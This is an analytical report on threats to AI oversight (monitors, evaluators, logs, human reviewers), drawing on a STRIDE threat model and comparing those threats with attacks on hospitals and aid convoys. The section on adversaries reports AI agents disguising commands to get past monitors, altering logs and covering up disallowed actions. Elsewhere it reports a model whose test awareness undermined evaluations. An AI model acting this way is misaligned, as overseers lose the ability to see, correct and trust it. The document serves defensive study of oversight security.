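# Attacks on AI Oversight: What the Targeting of Hospitals, Aid Convoys and Monitors Suggests

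## What is AI oversight infrastructure, and where can it be attacked?

AI oversight infrastructure is the people, software, hardware and institutions that watch, test, restrain or stop an AI system. Developers need it because they cannot yet predict with confidence how an advanced system will behave once people start using it. AI companies run some of it, and governments and independent testers run other parts. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and to keep automatic records. The need for oversight has grown with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human involvement. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, an agent's mistake can do damage, such as deleting files, before anyone has read its output.

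Most research on oversight examines whether it works, and far less examines who might want to break it. A check that catches honest errors well can still fail against someone trying to defeat it. When a check works well, people also trust it more and let the AI system do more under it, so an attacker gains more by removing it.

### The parts of AI oversight

The parts differ a good deal in maturity. Companies have run some of them for years, while others exist mainly on paper.

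- A monitor is a system or person that watches what an AI does while it runs and can raise an alarm or block an action. OpenAI runs one over its internal coding agents. As Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported, it uses the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. A monitor that works after the fact can raise an alarm but cannot prevent the first harmful act.
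- A guardrail is software that filters or restricts what goes into or comes out of an AI model. Anthropic has classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It pays outsiders who find ways past them, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.
- An evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often with special access to them. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.
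- A log is a record of what the AI system did. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In a tamper-evident log, anyone who checks the record can detect a later change or deletion.
- A shutdown control pauses or stops the system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the plainest case, a stop button on a factory robot that helps a worker with assembly.
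- A human reviewer looks at what the AI did, or wants to do, and decides whether it may stand. At OpenAI, people review the more severe alerts from the coding monitor within 30 minutes.
- Incident reporting passes word of failures and misuse to others who could suffer the same. Anthropic, for instance, published an account of how it detected and blocked an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models.
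- Checks on chips and data centres are still largely proposals. The idea is that trusted hardware would produce statements about who is running what, where and how much, which a regulator or a treaty partner could rely on without seeing the software itself.

Monitoring has spread fastest. By 2026, nearly all of the most advanced AI systems ran under some kind of monitor. These monitors vary widely in rigour, and the researchers who work on them accept that they are imperfect and open to attack.

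Developers use these parts in layers. For the company's internal use of AI, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists after-the-fact monitoring, classifiers that block actions, review of code changes, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach). Layers add protection only to the extent that they fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once, and AI oversight is prone to it because AI now does much of the overseeing. OpenAI mainly uses its most powerful models to monitor agents built on its own models. A flaw shared by agent and monitor could hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, though OpenAI also runs older models as additional monitors.

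### Why compare it with hospitals and aid convoys?

A protected enabler is a person, site or service that others depend on and that rules place off limits to attack. Hospitals, aid convoys and weapons inspectors are the standard examples. Destroying a hospital harms far more people than those inside, because many others depend on it to stay alive. The laws of war forbid attacks on hospitals and relief workers, with narrow exceptions. Hospitals and convoys are also easy to attack, because a hospital cannot move and must stay open to strangers, and a convoy must use existing roads, usually with little or no armed protection.

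Their safety therefore depends heavily on other people's restraint. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to be punished. It works only with attribution, which is establishing who carried out an attack to a standard that others accept. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve anything, which a hospital full of patients can rarely do. Aid organisations also use deconfliction, telling armed parties where protected sites and movements are so they can avoid hitting them, though the same information would help someone who wanted to hit them.

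AI oversight resembles hospitals, aid convoys and monitors in two respects. Others depend on it, since a regulator or customer who cannot inspect a model relies on the word of someone who has. It also seems thinly defended, judging by the research literature, which has concentrated on making oversight effective and mostly neglected its security. The resemblance is weaker in legal protection, because a law that requires a company to have human oversight does not forbid others from attacking the overseers.

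### The German threat model

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic public attempt to work out where human oversight can break. It comes from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the government's cybersecurity agency, which worked with two academics, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, who had also worked on the Sterz paper. It is a threat model, a structured list of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and what would stop them.

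They treat oversight as if it were an ordinary computer application, with the human overseers as one of its components. They map how information travels between the overseers and the AI system, its users, the software the overseers work with, their superiors, and an outside advisory board that supplies guidelines. Then they mark where a message passes from someone with fewer rights to someone with more, since attackers look for such crossings. The overseers have more connections than any other part of the diagram, which illustrates why they are a tempting target.

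Ditz and colleagues then list what needs protecting. The tangible items are the overseers' login credentials and users' personal data. The list also includes the usual computer security concerns of confidentiality, integrity (data and functions are correct) and availability (the system works when needed), as well as four conditions for effective oversight taken from Sterz and colleagues.

Sterz and colleagues base the four conditions on the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, they know which action to take and when, they are able to take it, and they want to.

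Power to intervene ("causal power") means the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. An overseer whose stop button is broken has only a pseudo-option, because pressing the button does nothing.

Knowledge of the system ("epistemic access") means knowing enough about its state, the risk and the available remedies to act well. It need not be complete, since an overseer can know when to stop the system even if there is a lot about it they don't know.

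An overseer has self-control if they can choose a course of action and follow it through. Boredom can take this away. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails without an attack. A threat can also take away self-control, because the person making it then steers what the overseer does.

Overseers have the right intentions ("fitting intentions") when they want to do the job. The extreme failure is hiring a saboteur as an overseer, but bad working conditions also erode good intentions over time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study that draws on workshops and job-design research, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

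Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also means well. Because their definition requires all four conditions, an attacker can defeat the overseer by removing any one of them.

Ditz and colleagues look for threats in each of the six STRIDE classes, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published in 1999 with Microsoft's products in mind. The table lists each class with the condition it destroys.

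| Class of threat | What happens | Condition it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| False identity (spoofing) | Someone acts under an overseer's name | Control over one's own actions |
| Tampering | Someone alters the AI system, its data or its messages | Knowledge of the system |
| Deniable actions (repudiation) | Someone carries out forbidden operations and hides the trace | Any of the four, depending on who does it and why |
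| Disclosure | Someone reads what they have no right to read | None directly |
| Denial of service | The overseers' tools or network stop working | Knowledge of the system; power to intervene |
| Gaining privileges | The AI system acquires rights that match its overseers' | Power to intervene |

Some of these matches are closer than others. Tampering clearly attacks knowledge, because the overseers still believe they understand a system that now behaves differently. The tampering may happen before the system arrives, through a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches a target by altering software or services the target trusts. False identity fits its condition less well. Ditz and colleagues reason that the overseer has lost control of "their" actions because the system attributes the intruder's actions to them. But the real overseer can still think and choose freely, and has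 instead lost the exclusive use of their own authority.

Disclosure removes none of the four conditions, because an overseer whose files have leaked can still see, decide and act. But leaked material can include credentials, which an intruder can use to act under a false identity, so disclosure should not be ranked last.

Ditz and colleagues give a good example of denial of service. In an eye clinic, an AI system reads retinal scans and suggests diagnoses, which doctors check on the clinic's computers. If an attack takes down the clinic's network, the scanner can still run by itself, so emergency examinations continue, but nobody can oversee them effectively. Engineers say that a safeguard like this fails open, meaning that the system it guards keeps running when the safeguard breaks. If the system stops instead, the safeguard fails closed, which in the clinic would leave patients without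 an examination. The harm from disabling a monitor therefore depends heavily on which of these the designers chose, long before any attack.

The class of deniable actions is too broad. It includes both bribery, as a threat to right intentions, and coercion, as a threat to control over one's own actions, because an overseer who can edit the logs can hide what a briber or blackmailer made them do. But a bribed overseer who approves a dangerous action does the damage even if the log is perfect. STRIDE has no class for a person who changes sides because it was designed for software.

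The model has other gaps. Ditz and colleagues do not rate the threats by how easy they are to carry out or how much harm they would do, though they say anyone applying the model should. Superiors have the highest privileges in the diagram, but the summary of affected parts lists them only under false identity, as people an attacker might impersonate. An instruction from the real chief executive to ignore a problem would pass every identity check. The model also covers only one organisation overseeing one system, so it mostly leaves out external evaluators, incident databases and checks on chips.

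A newer survey, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), treats threats to oversight as a separate category and adds a threat that STRIDE handles poorly, which it calls oversight degradation. Too many alerts, approval requests or records can overwhelm the people or programs doing the monitoring. The servers and controls still work, but the attacker has used up the reviewers' attention. People who face constant confirmation requests start approving them without looking.

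### What an attacker might want

Sorting attacks by purpose is more useful for working out who would gain from them. An attacker may want to blind a monitor, corrupt its findings, steal what it holds, coerce its staff or discredit it.

Blinding is the crudest kind of attack. The attacker can use denial of service or overload to keep some act from being seen or stopped, perhaps only for an hour. But monitors can also miss things without being attacked. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing worry at Anthropic that monitors which read a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a monitor misses something, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether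 it is under attack or merely out of date.

Corrupting a monitor's findings is usually worse than silencing it. If a monitor goes silent, anyone checking can tell that something is wrong, but if it falsely reports all clear, people keep trusting it. An attacker could want a dangerous model to pass its tests, or a rival's safe model to fail. The model under test can also spoil the result without outside interference. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment (whether its goals and behaviour match what its makers intend), because the model so often said that it seemed to be in a test.

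Theft from evaluators or logs can do harm even though the oversight keeps working. Evaluators may hold access to unreleased models and detailed findings about what those models can do. Logs contain users' inputs and the details of every tool an agent used. As an evaluator's access gets closer to that of a company's own staff, which is what Anthropic intends for the outsiders it embeds, its findings improve, but there is also more to steal from it. After a bad leak, a developer might well give the next evaluator less access.

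Attackers can coerce or bribe staff to distort their judgement, and good software offers little protection against this. A small evaluator may have only a handful of people who understand a given test, which makes each of them worth pressuring. The threat could be to someone's career or visa, not only to their physical safety.

An attacker can discredit an evaluator without gaining access to anything. Most evaluators cannot stop a model themselves. They publish or pass on findings, which have force only if a company, regulator or customer believes them, so an attacker only has to persuade that audience that the evaluator is incompetent or partisan. STRIDE has no category for this. Ditz and colleagues mention an organisation's reputation as an example of what a threat model can protect, but do not include it in their own list. Such attacks can be hard to recognise because evaluators are sometimes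 wrong, and honest criticism of a bad test can look much like a campaign against a good one.

### Who the adversaries are

Ditz and colleagues name criminals who attack high-risk AI systems for ransom, and foreign governments that attack another country's critical infrastructure in hybrid or open conflict. A criminal wants payment, so availability and stolen data matter but the content of an evaluator's report does not. A state may attack oversight to disrupt the service it protects or to learn what a rival's models can do. Companies already plan for state opponents. When Anthropic set the goal of improving its internal testing, it wrote of staying ahead of state-sponsored groups with large teams working to get past its guardrails.

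Insiders already have the access that other attackers must gain. They include overseers who have been planted or bribed and employees with a grievance, and they should also include managers who find the oversight expensive or embarrassing. An insider may weaken oversight without doing anything that a security team would recognise as an attack, for example by cutting the reviewers' hours.

Competitors are arguably adversaries too, because a rival developer would profit from the confidential material an evaluator holds, or from doubt about a favourable test result. But breaking in would carry a serious legal risk, and the information may be out of date within months. Competitors are therefore probably the least likely of these adversaries to break in and among the most likely to try to discredit an evaluator's work.

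The AI agents being overseen can also attack oversight. Ditz and colleagues consider an agent that obtains an overseer's credentials, hides its actions by changing the logs, or gains enough rights to override an intervention. Some of this is no longer hypothetical. Lindsey describes AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. OpenAI has caught its coding agents disguising commands to get past monitors. In March 2026 the company said it had seen no sign of motives beyond finishing the assigned task. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that treats its monitor as an obstacle to the task will work against it even without a wider plan. Fines and prison might deter a human attacker but have no obvious equivalent for such an agent, so defenders must rely mostly on deterrence by denial.

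## What does the record of attacks on hospitals and aid convoys show?

Several organisations count attacks on hospitals and relief workers, which happen despite the laws of war. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recorded more than 10,400 attacks on health care in 29 countries and territories since 2018, with about 5,700 deaths and over 8,000 injuries, according to *An attack on healthcare every six hours* (2026), Global Issues' reprint of a UN News story. From January to August 2026, WHO recorded more than 900 attacks, about four a day, mostly in Ukraine, Lebanon and the occupied Palestinian territory.

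The Aid Worker Security Database, which the research group Humanitarian Outcomes maintains, counts victims rather than incidents. According to the group's *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026), attackers killed 350 aid workers in 2025, wounded 322 and kidnapped 235. The total of 907 is the highest on record, although deaths were down from a peak of 387 in 2024. Between 113 and 141 aid workers died in each year from 2016 to 2022, and 297 died in 2023. A few wars now account for most of the deaths, and 257 of the 350 in 2025 were in Gaza and Sudan.

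Published death tolls for aid workers in 2024 differ. Agence France-Presse (2026) gave 377, and two days later Farge (2026), writing for Reuters, gave 387. Both cited the same database, whose staff revise past years as they learn of more deaths. Their figure for 2024 was 383 in Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report* (2025) and later rose to 387, so the 377 is probably an older count.

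### How organisations count attacks

WHO counts as an attack any violence, threat or obstruction that interferes with health care during an emergency. The examples in WHO's *Attacks on health care initiative* (2020) range from the use of heavy weapons to intimidation and denial of access. A bombed ward and an ambulance that soldiers hold up at a checkpoint each count as one attack. WHO's *Attacks on health care in the West Bank* (2026) lists 98 attacks from January to July 2026. Of these, 92 involved obstruction and 66 involved force, with many involving both.

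Counting both in one total makes sense. In *Violence against healthcare in conflict*, a systematic review, Haar, Read and colleagues (2021) argue that the harm an incident does is not clearly related to how violent it was, because a threat can close a clinic just as a bomb can. In one West Bank study they reviewed, hospitals admitted 32% of the emergency patients whom the conflict had delayed on the way, compared with 13% of the others. The WHO total measures interference with care reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the amount of bombing.

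*Monitoring Attacks on Health Care as a Basis to Facilitate Accountability* (Meier, Rice and Bandara, 2021) describes how a report enters WHO's system. An approved partner, such as a local charity, fills in an online form. WHO's country office investigates the report and grades it as a rumour, possible, probable or confirmed, depending on the source. A social media post counts only as a rumour, while two eyewitness accounts given to a partner are enough for "confirmed". Headquarters then verifies the report before publication.

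The system is weakest at the country office, which needs a good working relationship with the national health ministry even though that ministry's government may have carried out the attack. Meier and colleagues think this is one reason some offices have shown little enthusiasm for the work, and they say a steep fall in reports in 2020 damaged the system's credibility. WHO also withholds the town, facility name and description of each attack, citing security and verification. It does not collect information about perpetrators because it has no mandate to.

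The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, a group of more than 40 organisations, tries to name perpetrators. It uses WHO's definition of an attack but counts only attacks by parties to a conflict, and it draws on press reports, local networks and confidential reports from aid agencies. Its report *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026) lists 2,546 incidents in 33 countries for 2025, while WHO recorded 1,385 in 19. The two counts are close in Ukraine (613 and 582), where investigators in government-held areas can work without much fear of reprisal, but much further apart in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Myanmar.

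Even two lists combined can miss many attacks. *Underestimating attacks* (Parada, Fast and colleagues, 2023) compared the attacks that WHO and the coalition's data collectors had each found in public sources for 2017, excluding Syria. Only 33 of the 254 separate attacks appeared on both lists. If each list had caught most of the attacks, most would have been on both. A standard rough estimate of the total multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap. With lists of similar length, that gives about 600 attacks, more than double the number recorded. This method assumes the two searches were independent, but both relied on English-language news and probably missed many of the same attacks, so even 600 may be too low. The coalition's data collectors have improved their searches since then.

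The aid worker figures are narrower, since most health workers killed in wars, such as nurses at public hospitals, are not aid workers. The coalition recorded 455 health workers killed in 2025, of whom only 19 were local staff in the international aid system. The 907 also excludes the 280 aid workers whom states arrested or detained in 2025, because Humanitarian Outcomes lists detentions separately. The Aid Worker Security Database (2025) warned that the real number of detentions in Myanmar was probably much higher than its own count, because the authorities had persecuted the journalists and human rights monitors who would have documented them.

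A falling count can therefore be bad news. The coalition's total fell by about 30% in 2025, from the 3,623 incidents in 2024 cited in Doctors Without Borders' *States are failing to protect civilians and medical care during war*. Most of the fall came from the Palestinian territory, where there was a ceasefire in Gaza for part of the year, and violence rose in 13 countries. The coalition also warns that some apparent improvements reflect clinics that have closed and aid staff who have left after funding cuts. These losses leave fewer clinics to attack and fewer people to report attacks.

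### How many attacks were deliberate?

Haar and colleagues examined 1,479 papers and selected 45 for close reading. Only three concentrated on who the attackers were or what they wanted. Few tested whether attackers had targeted health care in particular or had been violent towards everyone, and those that suggested a motive mostly inferred it from the circumstances. The review covered only research in English from before 2020, and that research follows public attention. Studies of Afghanistan concentrated on a single hospital bombing, and there was no study of Sudan.

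Four of the same researchers later took a firmer line in *Have attacks on healthcare become the new normal?* (Blanchet, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2023), writing that combatants in Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar "systematically target" health facilities and ambulances. They may well be right about all three wars, but the paper is a short commentary without new data and does not establish the claim. They also concede that there is little evidence about why such attacks have become normal.

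Intent is hard to establish because attackers seldom explain themselves. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition relies on what witnesses could see, such as uniforms, weapons and what the attackers took. If fighters break into a clinic and take only medicine, they probably needed medicine. If someone shoots a doctor in the street outside a hospital, it is hard to tell from the location whether the attacker was waiting for the doctor or shooting at whoever was there.

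In a much-studied attack on 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to US forces. In April 2016, the US military published its investigation, concluding that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized, after equipment failed and people at several levels made errors. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, and said the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Its explanation is detailed and quite plausible, but the military was judging its own strike, and MSF never got the independent inquiry it asked for.

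No such explanation fits Syria. Physicians for Human Rights, a US-based group that investigates attacks on medical staff, documented about 600 attacks on medical facilities in the war's first decade and attributed roughly nine in ten to the Syrian government and its allies, chiefly Russia. Both governments denied targeting hospitals. In Aleppo, bombs hit the hospital known as M10 at least three times within a week in the autumn of 2016. A crew can hit the wrong building once, but after years of strikes on hospitals in opposition-held areas, commanders who wanted to avoid hospitals had had ample opportunity to learn their locations. The pattern is strong evidence of a policy, although it does not show whether any particular strike was part of it.

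WHO's categories are of limited use in such a case. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, pointed out that the category "violence with a heavy weapon" is so broad that it can obscure what happened. In Syria, the kind of weapon helped identify the attacker. The opposition had no air force, so if a bomb fell from a plane, a government had probably dropped it.

The attack on an aid convoy at Urum al-Kubra, west of Aleppo, shows how hard it can be to establish intent, even with a serious inquiry. On 19 September 2016, trucks from a UN and Syrian Arab Red Crescent convoy were attacked while unloading there, and at least ten people died. An internal UN board of inquiry concluded that December that the attack had come from the air, but it could not establish who was responsible and said it lacked the evidence to call the attack deliberate. Three months later another UN body, the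 Commission of Inquiry on Syria, found that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack and had planned it meticulously. Syria and Russia denied involvement. The commission's finding went further than the board's but did not contradict it. A count of deliberate attacks would have excluded this one at the end of 2016 but might have included it a few months later.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan

Russian forces were behind over 95% of the 613 incidents in Ukraine in 2025, according to the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Ukraine* (2026). Many of the hospital bombings came during wider assaults on towns, as one would expect from forces that fire with little regard for what they hit. At least 67 of the 87 health workers killed were military medics, many of them at the front. "Double-tap" strikes, in which a second weapon hits the same place after rescuers have arrived, are harder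 to attribute to indifference. These strikes killed and injured ambulance crews.

Russia denies targeting civilians. After a missile hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024, Russian officials blamed a Ukrainian air defence missile. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine examined the site and judged it highly likely that a Russian missile had hit the hospital directly.

In Gaza, the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2026) lists 432 incidents in 2025, in which at least 128 health workers died. By August 2026 all 36 of Gaza's hospitals had been damaged and only half were even partly working. Israel's main justification is that Hamas has used hospitals for military purposes. Under certain conditions, a hospital used this way can lose its legal protection. US intelligence agencies gave Israel's claim some support, concluding that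 Hamas had used the al-Shifa hospital complex. But the UN human rights office said in December 2024 that Israel had not given enough information to substantiate many of its claims about hospitals. Also in 2024, a UN commission of inquiry accused Israel of a concerted policy to destroy Gaza's health system, which Israel rejected.

An army's first account of an attack can be wrong, and it might go uncorrected if no other evidence emerges. In March 2025, Israeli troops near Rafah, in Gaza, killed 15 rescue and aid workers. The army first said that their vehicles had approached suspiciously, without headlights or emergency signals. Then a video surfaced from the phone of one of the dead, showing vehicles with their lights on. The army revised its account, blamed "professional failures" and dismissed an officer, but denied that its soldiers had executed anyone.

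Outsiders know least about Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since 2023. The coalition recorded 134 incidents there in 2025, including RSF drone and artillery strikes on hospitals. Both sides detained health workers they accused of helping the enemy. After the RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, WHO cited reports that attackers had killed more than 460 patients and companions at the city's maternity hospital. The RSF denied it, and few independent observers could reach the city to check.

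### The spread of armed drones

Drones are changing how attacks happen and what investigators can learn from them. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition recorded 410 incidents in 2025 in which explosives delivered by drone affected health care, up from 286 in 2024, although its total count of incidents fell. Drones accounted for 34% of incidents involving explosive weapons, compared with 16% the year before. State forces were reportedly responsible for 90% of the drone incidents, and Russia's alone for over 70%. In Ukraine the number more than doubled, to 296. In Sudan it rose from 3 to 24, and the RSF was responsible for most of those.

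Drones also hit four aid convoys in Ukraine in one week in May 2026, the UN's humanitarian office said in a statement carried in allAfrica's *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026). The office worries that cheap drones put explosive weapons within reach of many more groups. That is already happening in Colombia, where attacks with armed drones quadrupled between 2024 and 2025.

The operator of a first-person-view drone guides it onto the target using live video. An operator who flies one into a marked ambulance in daylight cannot easily claim to have mistaken it for something else, as the crew at Kunduz did with the hospital. Attackers in Ukraine have posted such footage on social media, giving investigators evidence they would rarely get from an artillery strike. But only about a fifth of the short-range drones in the Ukrainian incidents were of this type. Long-range drones generally fly to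 coordinates set before launch, and those coordinates may be wrong.

### Few consequences for attackers

In May 2016 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2286, which condemned attacks on health care and demanded that states investigate them and hold those responsible to account. Ten years later the coalition reported that no state had yet described what it had done to comply. *A Decade of Failure* (Amon and Haar, 2026) says the resolution had little impact on how perpetrators behaved. Amon and Haar co-chair the coalition, so they are summarising their own organisation's finding. The heads of WHO, MSF and the International Committee of the Red Cross agreed, describing the situation as "even worse compared to 10 years ago" in a joint call published by WHO (2026).

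Attacks have persisted, but the evidence that they have become more frequent is weaker than these statements suggest. In 2021, Haar and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether attacks were increasing, because there was no baseline. Since then, WHO has extended its system to more countries and the coalition's searches have improved, and either change alone would raise the count. Deaths of aid workers, which have roughly tripled since 2022, are probably a better guide because a death is harder to overlook than a threat.

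Attackers are rarely punished, even though they can often be identified. Altaf Musani, a WHO director, told journalists in August 2026 that of the more than 10,000 attacks WHO had verified, "not a single one has entered the accountability system". WHO does not track perpetrators, so it may not know of every case. One officer did lose a post over the killings near Rafah, but that is a light punishment for 15 deaths. The coalition linked 64% of the incidents in 2025 to state forces, and in many cases it could name the army. Deterrence by punishment needs someone willing and able to punish. This has mostly been missing even for attacks on hospitals, which almost everyone condemns, and an AI evaluator would have less public sympathy than a hospital.

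Nobody knows what share of the attacks was deliberate. WHO staff sort reports into targeted and untargeted, according to Meier and colleagues, but WHO does not publish that label. The label also makes little difference to the total, because any direct hit counts as an attack, intended or not. The coalition's figures for state forces and armed groups show who did the damage but not why. The total of 10,400 is therefore not a count of deliberate attacks, but if even one in ten was deliberate, there have been more than 1,000 deliberate attacks since 2018.

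## Why do attackers strike what the rules protect?

Some attackers hit hospitals and aid convoys by mistake, but those who do it on purpose expect to gain something. What they hope to gain affects which defences work. Guards may deter a thief who wants a clinic's medicine, but they are little use against an air force that wants the clinic closed. Research on motives is thin and mostly concerns insurgents, but it is enough to distinguish the main motives and suggest when an attack is worthwhile for the attacker.

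### Seven motives

A single attack can serve several of these motives at once.

- Denying the enemy a service. A wounded fighter who gets surgery may return to battle, so destroying a hospital can weaken an army. Civilians lose it too. More than a year after the US strike on its hospital in Kunduz, MSF had still not resumed work in the region, and over a million people had no access to surgery, as Herbermann and Fleck (2017), in *Attacks depriving people of urgently needed health care*, reported.
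- Driving out a population. Patel, Gibson-Fall and colleagues (2016), in *Documenting attacks on health workers and facilities in armed conflicts*, list this among the political motives for attacking health care. People who cannot get treatment have a strong reason to leave, and the attacker may want the territory without them.
- Punishing suspected support. Tobias Vestner, a security specialist in Geneva, told Herbermann and Fleck that some forces strike health care in rebel-held areas mainly to terrorise and punish people they suspect of helping the rebels. Health workers can be the ones punished. In the Central African Republic, those interviewed by Kostandova, OKeeffe and colleagues (2024), in *It's normal to be afraid*, described attacks in retribution for treating an armed group's enemies.
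- Weakening a rival's claim to govern. Islamic State's Afghan branch attacks aid workers partly to embarrass the Taliban, who now run the country, according to the GWU Program on Extremism, a research centre at George Washington University. The attacks help it portray the Taliban as dependent on foreigners for basic services and unable to protect them.
- Seizing resources. One person told Kostandova and colleagues that attackers look first for the cash box, then for medicine to resell, then for equipment, and may burn the place down if they find nothing. Other attackers want information. In *Impacts of attacks to female health care workers in three territories*, a Colombian health worker recalls armed men waking her with a knife at her throat because they needed information from the hospital.
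- Removing witnesses. Doctors and aid workers see who has been hurt, and often how. Evidence for this motive is scarce, partly because the Aid Worker Security Database excludes human rights workers and election monitors, as Humanitarian Outcomes (2026) explains in its definitions. Those are the people an attacker with something to hide would most want gone.
- Rewarding fighters. A former commander of Al Shabaab, the Islamist insurgent group in Somalia, said its young fighters were not paid regularly and that the freedom to attack whom they liked was "a kind of payment". Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report 2017* (2017) quotes the interview.

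Some violence fits none of these. Patel and colleagues also mention personal disputes and disagreements over a patient's treatment.

No good figures exist for how common each motive is. Humanitarian Outcomes classed 27% of 1,083 attacks on aid workers from 2011 to 2016 as political, 14% as purely economic and 22% as incidental, meaning the victims were in the wrong place, for example in crossfire. It could not assign a motive to the other 37%. The "political" class is also very broad, covering most of the motives above as well as attacks in which a political group also made money.

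### Aid and insurgents in Afghanistan

*A strategic logic of attacking aid workers* (Narang and Stanton, 2017) makes the best-known argument that these attacks are strategic. Aid organisations try to stay neutral, but when they run a clinic they do work people expect of a government, and the government can gain support from it. Insurgents therefore weaken the government when they drive the organisation out. Narang and Stanton tested this with records of attacks in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2012, comparing areas over time, and found evidence that insurgents targeted aid workers where aid services probably strengthened support for the government.

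That pattern fits the theory, but location alone does not establish motive. Aid organisations choose where to work and insurgents choose where to fight, so they may meet more often in some areas for reasons unrelated to who gets credit for a clinic. The same pattern would appear if insurgents wanted to punish aid workers they took for government allies.

*Aid as a Tool against Insurgency* (Sexton 2016) provides stronger causal evidence. It studies US counterinsurgency aid, which pro-government forces distributed to win people over. Some of this aid varied at random because of how officials administered it, so Sexton could separate its effect from the reasons for sending it. Aid reduced insurgent violence in districts that pro-government forces already controlled, but caused a significant increase in contested districts. Sexton attributes the increase to insurgents using violence to resist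 projects that would undermine their position. In a contested district, a project could affect which side gains control.

But this aid came from one side in the war, so the result may not hold for a neutral relief organisation. Sexton also measured insurgent violence in general, not attacks on aid workers. The insurgents may have been fighting the projects or the forces that arrived with them. The effects varied with the type of project, and changes in the wider war could outweigh them.

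Taking aid away can also make a place more violent. Graham (2026), in *Aid shocks and political conflict*, found that the sudden disruption of US foreign aid in 2025 substantially increased conflict, including battles and riots.

### What armed groups say about their reasons

For a 2017 Humanitarian Outcomes report, local research partners interviewed 40 members of various ranks from Al Shabaab, the Taliban and the Haqqani network, a Taliban ally. Nearly all accused aid organisations of corruption, but they seldom gave this as a reason for serious violence. Instead, they said aid organisations spied, competed with them for authority, made people dependent or broke religious rules. An Al Shabaab revenue collector wanted people to rely less on aid because otherwise "we can't control both the people and agencies".

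Junior fighters tended to call all aid workers spies or enemies of Islam, while senior members could often name particular organisations and say what they did well. One Al Shabaab district commander called MSF useful because it had treated the group's wounded. Nobody said that aid groups could never work in their area. Their conditions included obeying the group's religious rules, employing no women and making payments. Al Shabaab took between 10% and 30% from the agencies it taxed, depending partly on how far it trusted them not to spy.

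Attackers can also use violence to bargain with aid organisations. The Taliban once forced an aid organisation to close clinics in three Afghan provinces because they wanted it to provide more and better medical care, and the organisation agreed to do so.

The interviews are the most direct evidence available, but people who have used violence have reasons to make it sound justified. The accusation of spying always came in general terms, without evidence. It might have been a sincere fear, a cover for extortion, or a sign that the group wanted no outsiders watching. Mines (2023) faces a similar problem with Islamic State's Afghan branch, which publicly accuses aid organisations of spying, distributing harmful medicine and corrupting Muslims' faith. Mines's argument that these accusations serve a strategy of destabilising Afghanistan is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference. The forty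 interviewees were reached through local contacts and cannot represent armed groups in general. Humanitarian Outcomes could link only 24% of the attacks it recorded to a known organised group.

### Hospitals and later fighting in Syria

If attackers close hospitals to prepare for an offensive or to make people leave, fighting and displacement should follow. *Exploring relationships between conflict intensity, forced displacement, and healthcare attacks* (Tarnas, Hamze and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in Syria from 2016 to 2022. The researchers used records from the Syrian American Medical Society, which provides care there and documents attacks on its own and other organisations' facilities. The records list 541 attacks, 84% of them from the air. Some attacks had several rounds of strikes, and the researchers counted each round separately.

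They then compared these attacks with a separate database of fighting, week by week in 22 districts. After a week with one round of attacks on health care, other fighting was 37% higher than after a week with none, allowing for the amount of fighting in the previous four weeks. After two rounds it was 44% higher, and after three or more there was no clear difference.

Tarnas and colleagues had monthly displacement figures for whole provinces. Months with four or more rounds had about two and a half times as much displacement as months with none. Displacement was about a third higher one month after a single round and about 50% higher after three months. Two or three rounds made no clear difference at any point.

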